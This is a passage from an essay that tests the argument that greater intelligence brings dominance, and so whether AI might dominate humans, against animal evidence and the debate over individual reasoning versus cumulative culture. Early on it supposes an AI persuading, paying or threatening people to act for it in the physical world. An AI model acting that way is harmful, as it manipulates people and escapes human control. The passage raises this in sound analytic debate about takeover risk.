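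The Emu War is a weak counterexample to the claim that dominance follows intelligence. The emus won against a small force using an unsuitable method, and Australians later turned to bounties and fences. The emus also had no influence over whether the land became wheat fields. The episode does show that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee success at the first attempt, which matters if an AI's plan has to work the first time.

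Cegłowski's other example is that Stephen Hawking, one of the most brilliant physicists of his time, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Boing Boing retold it ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so the example separates intelligence from the physical means to act, which an AI running on a server may also lack.

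But Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. Unlike cats, people understand arguments, offers of money and threats, so an AI could use these to get people to do physical things for it. The example is good evidence that intelligence needs some way to act on the world, but much weaker evidence that an AI would lack one.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that human dominance over chimpanzees is only one case, and considers other animals of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with leopards and lions. They are presumably smarter than either, but leopards and lions kill them fairly often, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to make themselves safe.

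The author knew of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out the less smart ones that threaten them, or in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem. He or she calls the post "underinformed musings" and invites corrections from people who know more about animals.

Chimpanzees and leopards make a better test than the elephants and moths that AI Impacts mentions. An elephant and a moth, like a chimpanzee and a mouse, seldom want the same things, but a leopard that wants to eat a chimpanzee is clearly in conflict with it.

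A defender of the rule could still say, as with the mice, that the difference in intelligence is too small, and this may be right. But the defender then needs a way to judge the size of the gap before seeing who wins. Otherwise, any failure of the rule could be explained by saying that the gap was too small.

One reader of the post suggested a reason why outright dominance might be rare in nature, using a model that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for something worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a "dove" backs down if the other fights. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share equally on average, and two hawks have an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*. If injury costs more than the prize is worth, natural selection settles on a mixture in which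 the proportion of hawks is

$$p = \frac{V}{C}$$

If the prize is worth 2 points and an injury loses 8, only a quarter of contestants will be hawks, and most contests will end without a fight. The formula does not include intelligence. Contestants avoid fighting because an injury would harm them more than the prize would benefit them, which is why a stag often gives way to a rival without fighting.

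The model describes rivals of the same species, so it applies only loosely to chimpanzees and leopards. It does suggest one way humans became unusual. A hunter with a bow or a gun can kill a leopard at little risk, so the danger that restrains most animals hardly restrains the hunter. Another reader of the post similarly suggested that intelligence becomes far more useful once an animal can make better weapons than its rivals are born with.

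### Bigger brains, longer lives and extinction

Biologists have also compared intelligence with success across many species, usually using brain size relative to body size as a rough measure of intelligence. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Daniel Sol and colleagues (2005) used records of more than 600 times people had released birds outside their native range. Because the records included failures, the researchers could compare the species that settled with those that died out. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more willing to try new behaviour.

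*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol et al., 2007) found that, in natural populations, bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower adult mortality. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain protects an animal by helping it cope with unfamiliar problems. These advantages are real but fall far short of dominance, since a parrot can settle in a new city without gaining control over the pigeons there.

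In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) examined 474 species with a method that separates the direct effect of a large brain from effects that run through other traits. They found no direct effect on vulnerability to extinction. Indirectly, a larger brain increased vulnerability because it went with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which make a species slower to replace the animals it loses.

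However, most threats to mammals today come from humans, so this result shows that being cleverer than most animals gives a species little protection when a far more powerful species wants its land. Defenders of the second species argument would expect this, since gorillas are clever too.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz of the Stuttgart Media University concludes instead from the work on birds and mammals that a trait can help individuals survive while making their species more likely to die out. He uses this in a broader argument against assuming that general intelligence is valuable. He suggests judging species by how long they last, because a measure such as technological achievement favours humans from the start.

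By that standard, humans have proved little. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, have been around for at least 2.7 billion years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is only one. A better match for the crabs would be the mammals, which go back more than 200 million years. Klotz acknowledges the further problem of survivorship bias, since the long-lived groups we can point to are the ones that happened not to die out. The horseshoe crab survived and countless other simple organisms did not, but neither outcome shows whether simplicity is a good strategy.

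Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid strike and its aftermath killed about three-quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Survivors tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists' lists of survival factors do not include intelligence, which Klotz considers significant. The omission would be stronger evidence if the researchers had tested for intelligence and found no effect, because they could not have listed a factor they did not measure.

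In his account, the mammals that survived the asteroid were small animals with modest brains, and their brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals spread into the places that dinosaurs had left empty. So mammals replaced dinosaurs as the main large animals on land because the asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs and mammals happened to be among the survivors, not because mammals outwitted them.

Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, and only about 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks even a well-aligned AI might share this weakness, because the ability to change the world tends to outpace the ability to predict the consequences. He says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence could also save a species, for example by deflecting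 an asteroid, but answers that no species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction.

Even if Klotz is right about all this, he hasn't refuted the second species argument, because lasting a long time is different from being in control. Horseshoe crabs outlived the dinosaurs but had no control over what happened to them. Cyanobacteria transformed the air that nearly every animal breathes, but they didn't direct the change. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. If humans destroyed themselves in the next thousand years, their intelligence would have been a poor long-term strategy, but they would still have wiped out other species. An AI could likewise dominate humans for a century and then fail.

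### The threshold reply

The best reply to the animal evidence is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* takes the view that something like this must be true. On this view, humans won because some qualitative difference separates them from every other animal, and the side with the extra ability beats the side without it. This doesn't require that smarter animals generally win. Differences in intelligence below the threshold, such as the one between chimpanzees and leopards, have very little effect on which animal dominates.

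This reply is reasonable, and it also explains why the animal record could mislead. Someone who had surveyed life on Earth three million years ago could have concluded from all the evidence that intelligence makes almost no difference to which species dominates, and would have predicted very badly what happened next. For the same reason, the example of chimpanzees and leopards can't show that a superintelligence would be harmless.

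But the reply removes most of the argument's evidence. If only minds above the threshold count, humans are the only living example, no matter how many species they dominate.

A more serious difficulty arises if the threshold is a fixed level of ability, with humans above it and gorillas below. Human history then supports the rule that a species above the threshold dominates those below it. This rule doesn't apply to humans and AI, because both would be above the threshold. To conclude that AI would dominate humans, a defender has to add one of two claims. One is that the more intelligent side still dominates when both are above the threshold. Comparisons between living species cannot support this, because humans are the only living species above it. The other is that there is a second threshold above human ability, and that AI will cross it.

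A defender might say that dominance depends on the size of the gap in intelligence rather than on any fixed level. Chimpanzees would then be too close to leopards to dominate them, while humans are far enough ahead of gorillas to do so. This version needs no new threshold, but AI would have to be far enough ahead of humans for the rule to apply, perhaps as far as humans are ahead of gorillas. No scale measures both gaps in the same units, so the comparison cannot show when AI would be far enough ahead.

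One reader of the post suggested that the next threshold might be the ability to live indefinitely and copy oneself. Another pointed to speed, comparing a human among fast AIs to someone who wakes for one day a month and finds each time that everyone else has moved on. A third doubted, much as Vinding did, that there could be another step like the human one.

The suggestions about copying and speed may well be right, but they come from thinking about computers, and the history of chimpanzees, leopards and gorillas doesn't make them more likely. The post's author regarded a further divide as "a genuinely open question" and had seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of one. The plausibility of another threshold depends partly on what the human threshold was. Several readers thought it was cumulative culture, which no individual mind could have produced alone.

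## Did humans gain their power from individual intelligence or from accumulated culture?

Anthropologists and psychologists have argued for decades about how an African ape came to live in almost every habitat on land and to dominate most of the animals there. Some think people reasoned their way past the defences of other species. Others credit know-how that people inherit from earlier generations and that no individual could have worked out alone. The second species argument fits better with the idea that people won by reasoning, because it attributes human dominance to human intelligence.

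### Outwitting plants and animals

Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution*, called the human way of life the "cognitive niche". A niche is how a species gets what it needs to live. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that benefits from not being eaten, so prey animals evolve speed, shells and burrows, and plants evolve poisons. These defences are genetic and cannot change within a lifetime. Most predators' methods of attack evolve just as slowly, which keeps the two sides roughly in balance.

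Humans upset this balance because they can plan. A person forms a mental model of cause and effect, uses it to work out a series of steps, and so attacks in a way that the prey's ancestors never faced. Tooby and DeVore called these "surprise" attacks. They argued that the speed of such attacks explains why so many species died out when humans spread into new habitats, and how humans gained access to thousands of new foods, such as burrowing animals, bone marrow and plants that are poisonous until cooked.

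Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, illustrates the idea with an anthropologist's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at the entrance. They light crusts of old termite nest there, because these burn slowly and give off thick smoke. Then they watch for smoke from the other exits and seal them. On one occasion, the hunters had dug several holes without finding the armadillo. One of them tied a knot in a long vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it, while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They marked the place, laid the vine along the ground to check the distance, and found the armadillo on the first try. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest.

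Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, distinguished two sorts of intelligence. A "dedicated intelligence", such as a bird's ability to navigate by the stars, evolved to solve one kind of problem. "Improvisational intelligence" finds solutions to problems the species has never met before. One of their examples is the !Kung San hunter of southern Africa, who tips his arrows with poison from a single local species of beetle that is toxic only as a larva. Evolution could not have prepared anyone's brain for that beetle. The hunter relies on a local fact that would be useless, or dangerously misleading, somewhere else.

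Only one species is very good at improvising, which is odd if improvisation is so useful. According to the theory, this is because brains use a lot of energy and several other things had to be in place first. Pinker lists hands that can grip, a diet that included meat, and life in groups. Tooby and DeVore added that walking upright let people bring materials together from different places and carry away what they made. So even under the theory that gives reasoning the most credit, reasoning isn't enough by itself, and a dolphin that understood cause and effect as well as a human still couldn't make a spear.

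Culture also has a place in this theory. Language lets people share their discoveries while losing almost nothing themselves. Pinker points out that someone who teaches a friend to fish does not forget how to do it. But he thinks that reasoning, cooperation and language mainly explain human power, and he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond "what we call 'history'".

### Know-how that nobody could invent alone

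Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, thought this gave individuals far too much credit. They agreed that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and causal reasoning, but argued that no individual is smart enough to work out how to live in even one of the habitats humans occupy. They asked readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C.

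The Inuit survived in the region with a great deal of equipment. Their winter footwear had five layers, and women sewed it with needles that made holes narrower than the thread, to keep water out. Families lived in snow houses lined with skins, where the air could reach 10 to 20 °C without melting the walls. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, probe the shape of the chamber with a curved piece of antler, and then wait, sometimes for hours, for a bit of down to move, signaling that a seal had come. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. These materials snap easily when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew along the back of the bow to take the strain.

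Boyd and colleagues doubted that any newcomer could work all this out before freezing or starving. They made the general claim in *The cultural evolution of technology*: "People don’t invent complex tools, populations do." Individuals make small changes, often by accident, and others copy the ones that seem to work.

Barrett and colleagues also say that learning from others makes knowledge easier to acquire, but Boyd and colleagues replied that this alone would not leave people better off. Suppose that knowing which plants are safe is worth 10 points and that finding out for oneself takes effort worth 4, so an investigator gains 6. A copier avoids that effort and gains the full 10 if the person copied is right. When copiers are rare, they do better than investigators, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them pick up outdated answers. Copying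 keeps spreading until copiers are right only 60% of the time. They then average 6 points, the same as everyone would gain if nobody copied.

So social learning has to do something besides save effort, and Boyd and colleagues suggested three possibilities. People can copy when a problem is hard and investigate for themselves when it is easy. They can start from a design that already works and improve it slightly, which is much easier than inventing one from scratch, and their children can start from the improved version. They can also copy whoever is most successful and combine one person's bow with another's way of tying the sinew. This can produce a better bow than anyone had, even if nobody involved understands why it is better.

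The keel of the West Greenland kayak came from a mix of deliberate experiment, copying and accident. When Inuit hunters acquired guns, they found that a kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates worked, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into the modern keel.

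It is hard to say which theory the story of the keel supports. Boyd and colleagues tell it as a story of luck and imitation, and the decisive step was an accident. But Reimer had noticed a problem, guessed at its cause and tried two solutions, one of which he borrowed by analogy from a different kind of boat, and this is close to what Pinker means by causal reasoning.

### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

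Something like an experiment also took place on King William Island. Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route round the north of North America. His expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with food for three years and a large library. Ice trapped the ships near the island in 1846. When food ran short, the crews abandoned the ships and tried to escape on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, and perhaps also of lead poisoning from their tinned food.

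The Netsilik, the Inuit of that area, had lived there for centuries. Their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", because there were so many animals. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. He and his crew survived and became the first people to sail the whole passage. He later used the same skills to reach the South Pole before his British rival, Robert Scott.

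Franklin's men presumably had much the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik, so intelligence can't explain why they starved where the Netsilik lived. Such a case could distinguish between the two explanations of human dominance, because the men had modern brains but lacked the relevant culture. It is strong evidence against the idea that individual intelligence is enough.

The comparison with Amundsen is weaker. He had only six companions, while more than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships, and even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed that many people in one place. Boyd and colleagues say that the British had two years to use their intelligence, but for most of that time they were able to live on their stores and had little reason to learn to hunt seals. By the time they needed the skills, many were probably too ill to learn them. They had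 also brought a great deal of culture from Britain, but most of it was useless on the ice.

Amundsen's success also required an unusual kind of mind. He learned in two winters what the Netsilik had developed over many generations, and no chimpanzee could have learned it, however long it lived with them.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a case without most of these complications, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew how to make the most complicated equipment. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so no examples were left to copy. Explorers who spent the winters of 1853 and 1861 with the Polar Inuit found that they had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and none of the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels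 that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in nearby streams.

In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada reached the Polar Inuit and brought the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted these at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Boyd and colleagues note that the kayaks the Polar Inuit used around 1900 looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they had learned the design from the migrants instead of recovering their own.

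The Polar Inuit probably still needed the tools they had lost, since they eagerly adopted kayaks when they had the chance. They remembered that kayaks and bows existed, so they knew what they were trying to make, but for about 40 years they couldn't make them. A larger group with more time might have managed. Even so, this is probably the best single piece of evidence that ordinary human intelligence cannot quickly replace lost know-how.

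### How many people does it take to keep a skill?

The Polar Inuit lost their experts suddenly, but Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that a population could also lose skills gradually because it was too small. His example was Tasmania, which people reached on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards bone tools disappear from the archaeological record.

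Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, through a population of *N* learners. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, and α (alpha) measures how much worse a typical copy is. Learners also guess differently about what the expert is doing, and β (beta) measures how widely their results spread. A few learners end up better than the expert, through luck or a good idea.

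Two things then pull in opposite directions. The best of *N* people is ahead of the average person by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a larger population has a better expert to copy. The average copy is worse than the expert by α − 0.577β. This is slightly less than α because the few very good copies raise the average. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

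$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 learners and β is 1. The expert is then 6.9 points ahead of the average. If α is 7, the average copy is about 6.4 points worse than the expert, so the new generation is on average about 0.5 points better than the old one. If α is 9, the average copy is 8.4 points worse than the expert, and the average falls by about 1.5 points.

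Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners at which a skill just holds steady:

$$N^{*} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta \,-\, 0.577}$$

Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α/β, and each increase of 1 in that ratio multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain the skill by about 2.7. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given skill from one another. The table shows what would happen to three skills if a population fell from 4,000 learners to 800.

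| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 600 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | about 1,700 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | about 4,500 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

The easiest of these skills keeps improving in the smaller population, but the middle one goes from slow improvement to decline. Henrich thought this matched Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The individuals in the model are equally able before and after the population shrinks, and only the number of people they can learn from changes. He later used the term "collective brain" for a connected population whose size and links determine how much know-how it can create and keep.

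Nobody had measured α or β for any real tool, though, and Henrich hoped archaeologists would do so by experiment. Until someone does, researchers may be tempted to infer that a skill was hard to copy just because people lost it.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the model and the history. Vaesen and colleagues objected first to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In most of the small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated this, and calculated that if people sometimes copy the expert and otherwise copy their parents, skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same. But Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population size and skill in simulations where people learn only from a parent or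 adopt whatever is most common. They also pointed out that people who notice a skill declining can practise more.

Their account of Tasmania is very different from Henrich's. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If so, Henrich's model fails in the case it was built for, because it predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Henrich's longer list of losses, which includes warm clothing, nets and barbed spears, consists partly of things Tasmanians may never have had. He had already argued that it would be just as puzzling if they had never developed them, since the people of Tierra del Fuego, in a similar climate, had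 nets, bows, sewn clothing and fine bone tools. That is a fair point about how small Tasmania's toolkit was, but it doesn't show that the toolkit shrank.

Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for how complex a society's culture was. Two of them, one of 10 groups in Oceania and one of 45 small farming and herding societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no such link. In four of those, only environmental risk predicted complexity, perhaps because people who may starve if a hunt fails put more work into their equipment.

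*Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) replied to Vaesen and colleagues by citing research on cities and languages and a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. The larger groups lost less of what they had been taught and improved on it more often. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and subtitled their answer "the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings".

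The experiment shows that group size can matter in the way Henrich described, but the archaeological studies suggest that other things often matter more. The model is also hard to test on real societies, because its *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. That may include distant neighbours, so a census of one island or tribe can be a poor measure of it. This helps to explain the six negative results, but it also makes the model harder to refute, because someone can usually suggest that a small group with complex tools had more contacts than the census shows.

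This dispute matters less to the question of what made humans powerful than its intensity suggests. Vaesen and colleagues deny that population size explains which societies had the most complex tools, but they do not claim that one clever person could invent a kayak.

### Do people understand what they copy?

The two theories make different predictions about how well people understand their tools. If tools are good because somebody reasoned out how they work, their makers should usually understand them, whereas if tools improve through copying and selection, their makers may have little idea why a design is good.

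Some traditions clearly work without much understanding. Boyd and colleagues report that taboos in Fiji stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the sea creatures most likely to poison them. The women all know the same taboos but explain them differently. In other cases, a person who relied on reason and experience would do worse than one who followed custom. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, mention bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. A sensible cook might stop as soon as it no longer tasted bitter, but the small amount of cyanide left would cause serious illness over the years.

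Derex and colleagues tested the idea in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Across 14 such chains, the wheels became much faster from the first person to the last. But when the researchers asked people to predict which of two wheels would win, those late in the chain did no better than those at the start. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. The theories were mostly wrong or incomplete, and they led some people to ignore half of the problem.

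François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and, contrary to the original result, found that people's understanding grew as the wheel improved. Adjusting a wheel with four weights is also a much smaller problem than designing a kayak. Participants could find good settings by chance in a few attempts, but almost no random arrangement of wood, bone and skin would make a boat.

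Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) studied the question outside the laboratory, among the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with powerful bows that they make themselves. The researchers asked them how various changes to a bow would affect the way it shoots. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics well and other parts poorly. It seems likely that people understand most traditional technology in this partial way, which fits badly with the view that inventors reason everything out and with the view that people copy blindly.

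In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurately people copy in everyday life, or whether culture usually has to pass on an understanding of causes as well as the technique.

### Children, apes and bees

If individual reasoning were the main difference between humans and other apes, young children should already reason better than apes before they have absorbed much culture. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study in *Science*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. Other tests were social, such as learning a solution by watching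 someone or following another's gaze. The children got about 74% of these right, and both species of ape about 35%.

So at age two, children's great advantage is in learning from others and reading their intentions, as the cultural theory predicts. However, the demonstrators in the social tests were humans, which probably put the apes at a disadvantage. The study also tested young children, but it was adults who drove other species from their land. Adults are far better than any chimpanzee at physical reasoning too, and the study does not show how much of this comes from brain growth and how much from years of being taught.

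Children also copy steps that serve no apparent purpose. In several experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some plainly unnecessary steps. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps, while children copy them all, as if the adult must have had a reason. Skipping them is more efficient for a simple box, but a child who skipped every seemingly pointless step when preparing bitter manioc could be poisoned.

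Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there was no convincing case of animals using social learning to build up complex behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 provide some evidence of this. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that held sugar water. To open it, a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red one, but pushing the blue tab earned no reward. Untrained bees given the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained a few bees by rewarding the first step as well, and later removed that extra reward. Fifteen untrained bees then each watched a trained bee, and five learned to open the box.

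Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. The animals could get peanuts from a machine by picking up a wooden ball, pulling out a drawer, holding it open and putting the ball inside. None worked it out in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

Animals can therefore learn from others what they apparently cannot invent, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. But humans designed the solutions and taught them to the first animals, so the bees and chimpanzees did not build up these skills over generations. The experiments show that both species have one ingredient of cumulative culture, which makes it more puzzling that they have achieved so little with it.

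Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that some animal traditions, such as the songs of humpback whales, accumulate changes but soon reach a limit, while human culture has no obvious limit. They suggested that human culture is open-ended because people can hold a long series of steps in mind and organise it into goals within goals, as when someone makes glue to fix a blade to a handle in order to hunt. If they are right, humans differ from other animals partly in how they think, and the cultural theory has to account for unusual minds just as much as the cognitive theory does.

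### What is still in dispute

The two theories now overlap more than their names suggest. Barrett and colleagues accept that knowledge builds up over generations like a ratchet, and that without this accumulation the benefits of improvisation would not outweigh its drawbacks. Boyd and colleagues accept that "sophisticated, flexible cognition is important too". Richerson and Boyd describe learning for oneself and learning from others as complementary, and think they use many of the same resources in the brain. Individual ingenuity matters most when conditions have just changed, because little existing knowledge is then worth copying. Nobody in this debate thinks that a person could acquire the skills of the Netsilik without learning from others, or that a chimpanzee could acquire them even with the Netsilik as teachers.

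They still disagree about which of the two did more. Pinker hoped that genetics would help, and predicted that researchers would find many genes that natural selection had favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or social life. Such genes would not settle the question, because Boyd and colleagues also expect selection for bigger brains. They argue that a large stock of useful culture rewards anyone who can learn and store more of it. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, doubts that genes explain some of these abilities. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children learn from the people around them how to imitate and how to work out what others think and feel.

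Heyes and the philosopher Ellen Clarke had earlier reviewed Henrich's book on the subject in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016). They were broadly sympathetic to his claim that humans dominate other creatures through the products of cumulative culture, not through the "smartness" of individuals. It is hard to deny that people use such products, including chainsaws, roads and land titles, when they displace gorillas. But the claim is incomplete as an explanation of why humans have chainsaws and gorillas don't, because gorillas lack the minds to build up such a culture.

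The premise that humans dominate because they are much more intelligent is true if "intelligent" includes the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. The AI Impacts version of the argument, which refers to "cognitive abilities", is broad enough to allow that reading. If "intelligent" means only what one mind can work out alone, the premise is at best half of the explanation. Franklin's crew had that kind of intelligence, but it did not save them. The evidence favours the view that humans needed both intelligence and culture, a possibility the earlier calculation left out by treating the two as rival hypotheses, each sufficient for dominance.

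A species' advantage in individual reasoning is then a poor guide to its advantage in power. A modest difference in how well apes copy, teach and plan could have started a process that widened the gap in power for thousands of generations, while their brains changed much less. On this account, humans dominate gorillas because humans have open-ended culture and gorillas do not. An AI that merely reasoned better than humans would not have the same advantage over them that humans have over gorillas, because humans would still have their culture.

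## Why did humans with modern brains stay few and weak for so long?

If individual intelligence gives a species power, humans should have become powerful soon after they acquired their present brains. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objected that they did not, quoting *Better without AI* (2023), an online book by former AI researcher David Chapman. Chapman complains that people who fear superintelligence rarely examine how it would lead to power. Some cite human dominance over chimpanzees, but he replies that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". In his view, the technologies that made humans powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from any rise in innate intelligence.

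The table compares brain size with population, a rough measure of human power. Most of the brain sizes come from *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), in which Jeremy DeSilva of Dartmouth College and colleagues averaged the brain sizes of 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last ice age and found no trend among them. The populations for 70,000 years ago and today are from Klotz, and the others are conventional estimates, which are very rough for early periods.

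| Time | Stage | Average brain volume | People alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* | about 1,460 cc | unknown |
| 70,000 years ago | Expansion out of Africa | about 1,460 cc | a few hundred thousand |
| 12,000 years ago | First farms | about 1,460 cc | perhaps 5 million |
| 5,000 years ago | Writing | disputed | tens of millions |
| 1800 | Early industry | about 1,300–1,350 cc | about 1 billion |
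| Today | | about 1,300–1,350 cc | over 8 billion |

People lived without farms for about the first 96% of the species' history and have had industry for less than 0.1% of it. If there were 300,000 people 70,000 years ago, the population doubled about every 14,000 years until farming began, about every 1,500 years from then until 1800, and about every 75 years since. Over those 70,000 years it grew more than 25,000-fold, while the average brain stayed the same size or became slightly smaller.

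### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. In DeSilva's data their brains averaged 1,459 cc, almost exactly the same as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* lists an average of 1,415 cc for Neanderthals overall and 1,567 cc for ten mostly late ones, compared with 1,499 cc for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the later Stone Age. Which species had the larger average brain therefore depends on which skulls are compared. Neanderthals also had heavier bodies, which usually go with larger brains.

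In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich suggested that the people who spread out of Africa might have been worse than Neanderthals at solving problems individually. DNA suggests that they had the advantage of a larger population, while Neanderthals lived in very small groups. Some archaeologists think they also had better weapons, such as bows. Henrich said that nobody knows exactly what set off the expansion, but that geneticists have found no obvious big change in DNA to explain it.

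He compared it with later expansions. The Inuit spread from Alaska to Greenland and replaced the Dorset, an earlier Arctic people, with the help of dog sleds, boats and bows, and of customs that kept distant communities in touch. About 6,000 years ago, one group in northern Australia began to spread, and eventually covered seven-eighths of the continent. They had new marriage rules, and rituals that brought many communities together for months at a time. Few people would attribute either expansion to a difference in brains.

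*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead credits a new way of thinking. On this account, *Homo sapiens* began to break the world down into mental symbols and rearrange them to imagine how things might be, and the resulting skill at planning let the species eliminate its rivals. This would fit the second species argument well, but it is hard to know how far Neanderthals lacked the ability. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes ring-shaped structures in Bruniquel Cave in France, which early Neanderthals apparently built about 176,000 years ago.

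Modern humans may have had no decisive advantage over Neanderthals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations in 2019 and found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could have been enough to drive them extinct within 10,000 years. Changes in climate and new diseases may have contributed. Modern humans also absorbed some Neanderthals, and most people outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from them.

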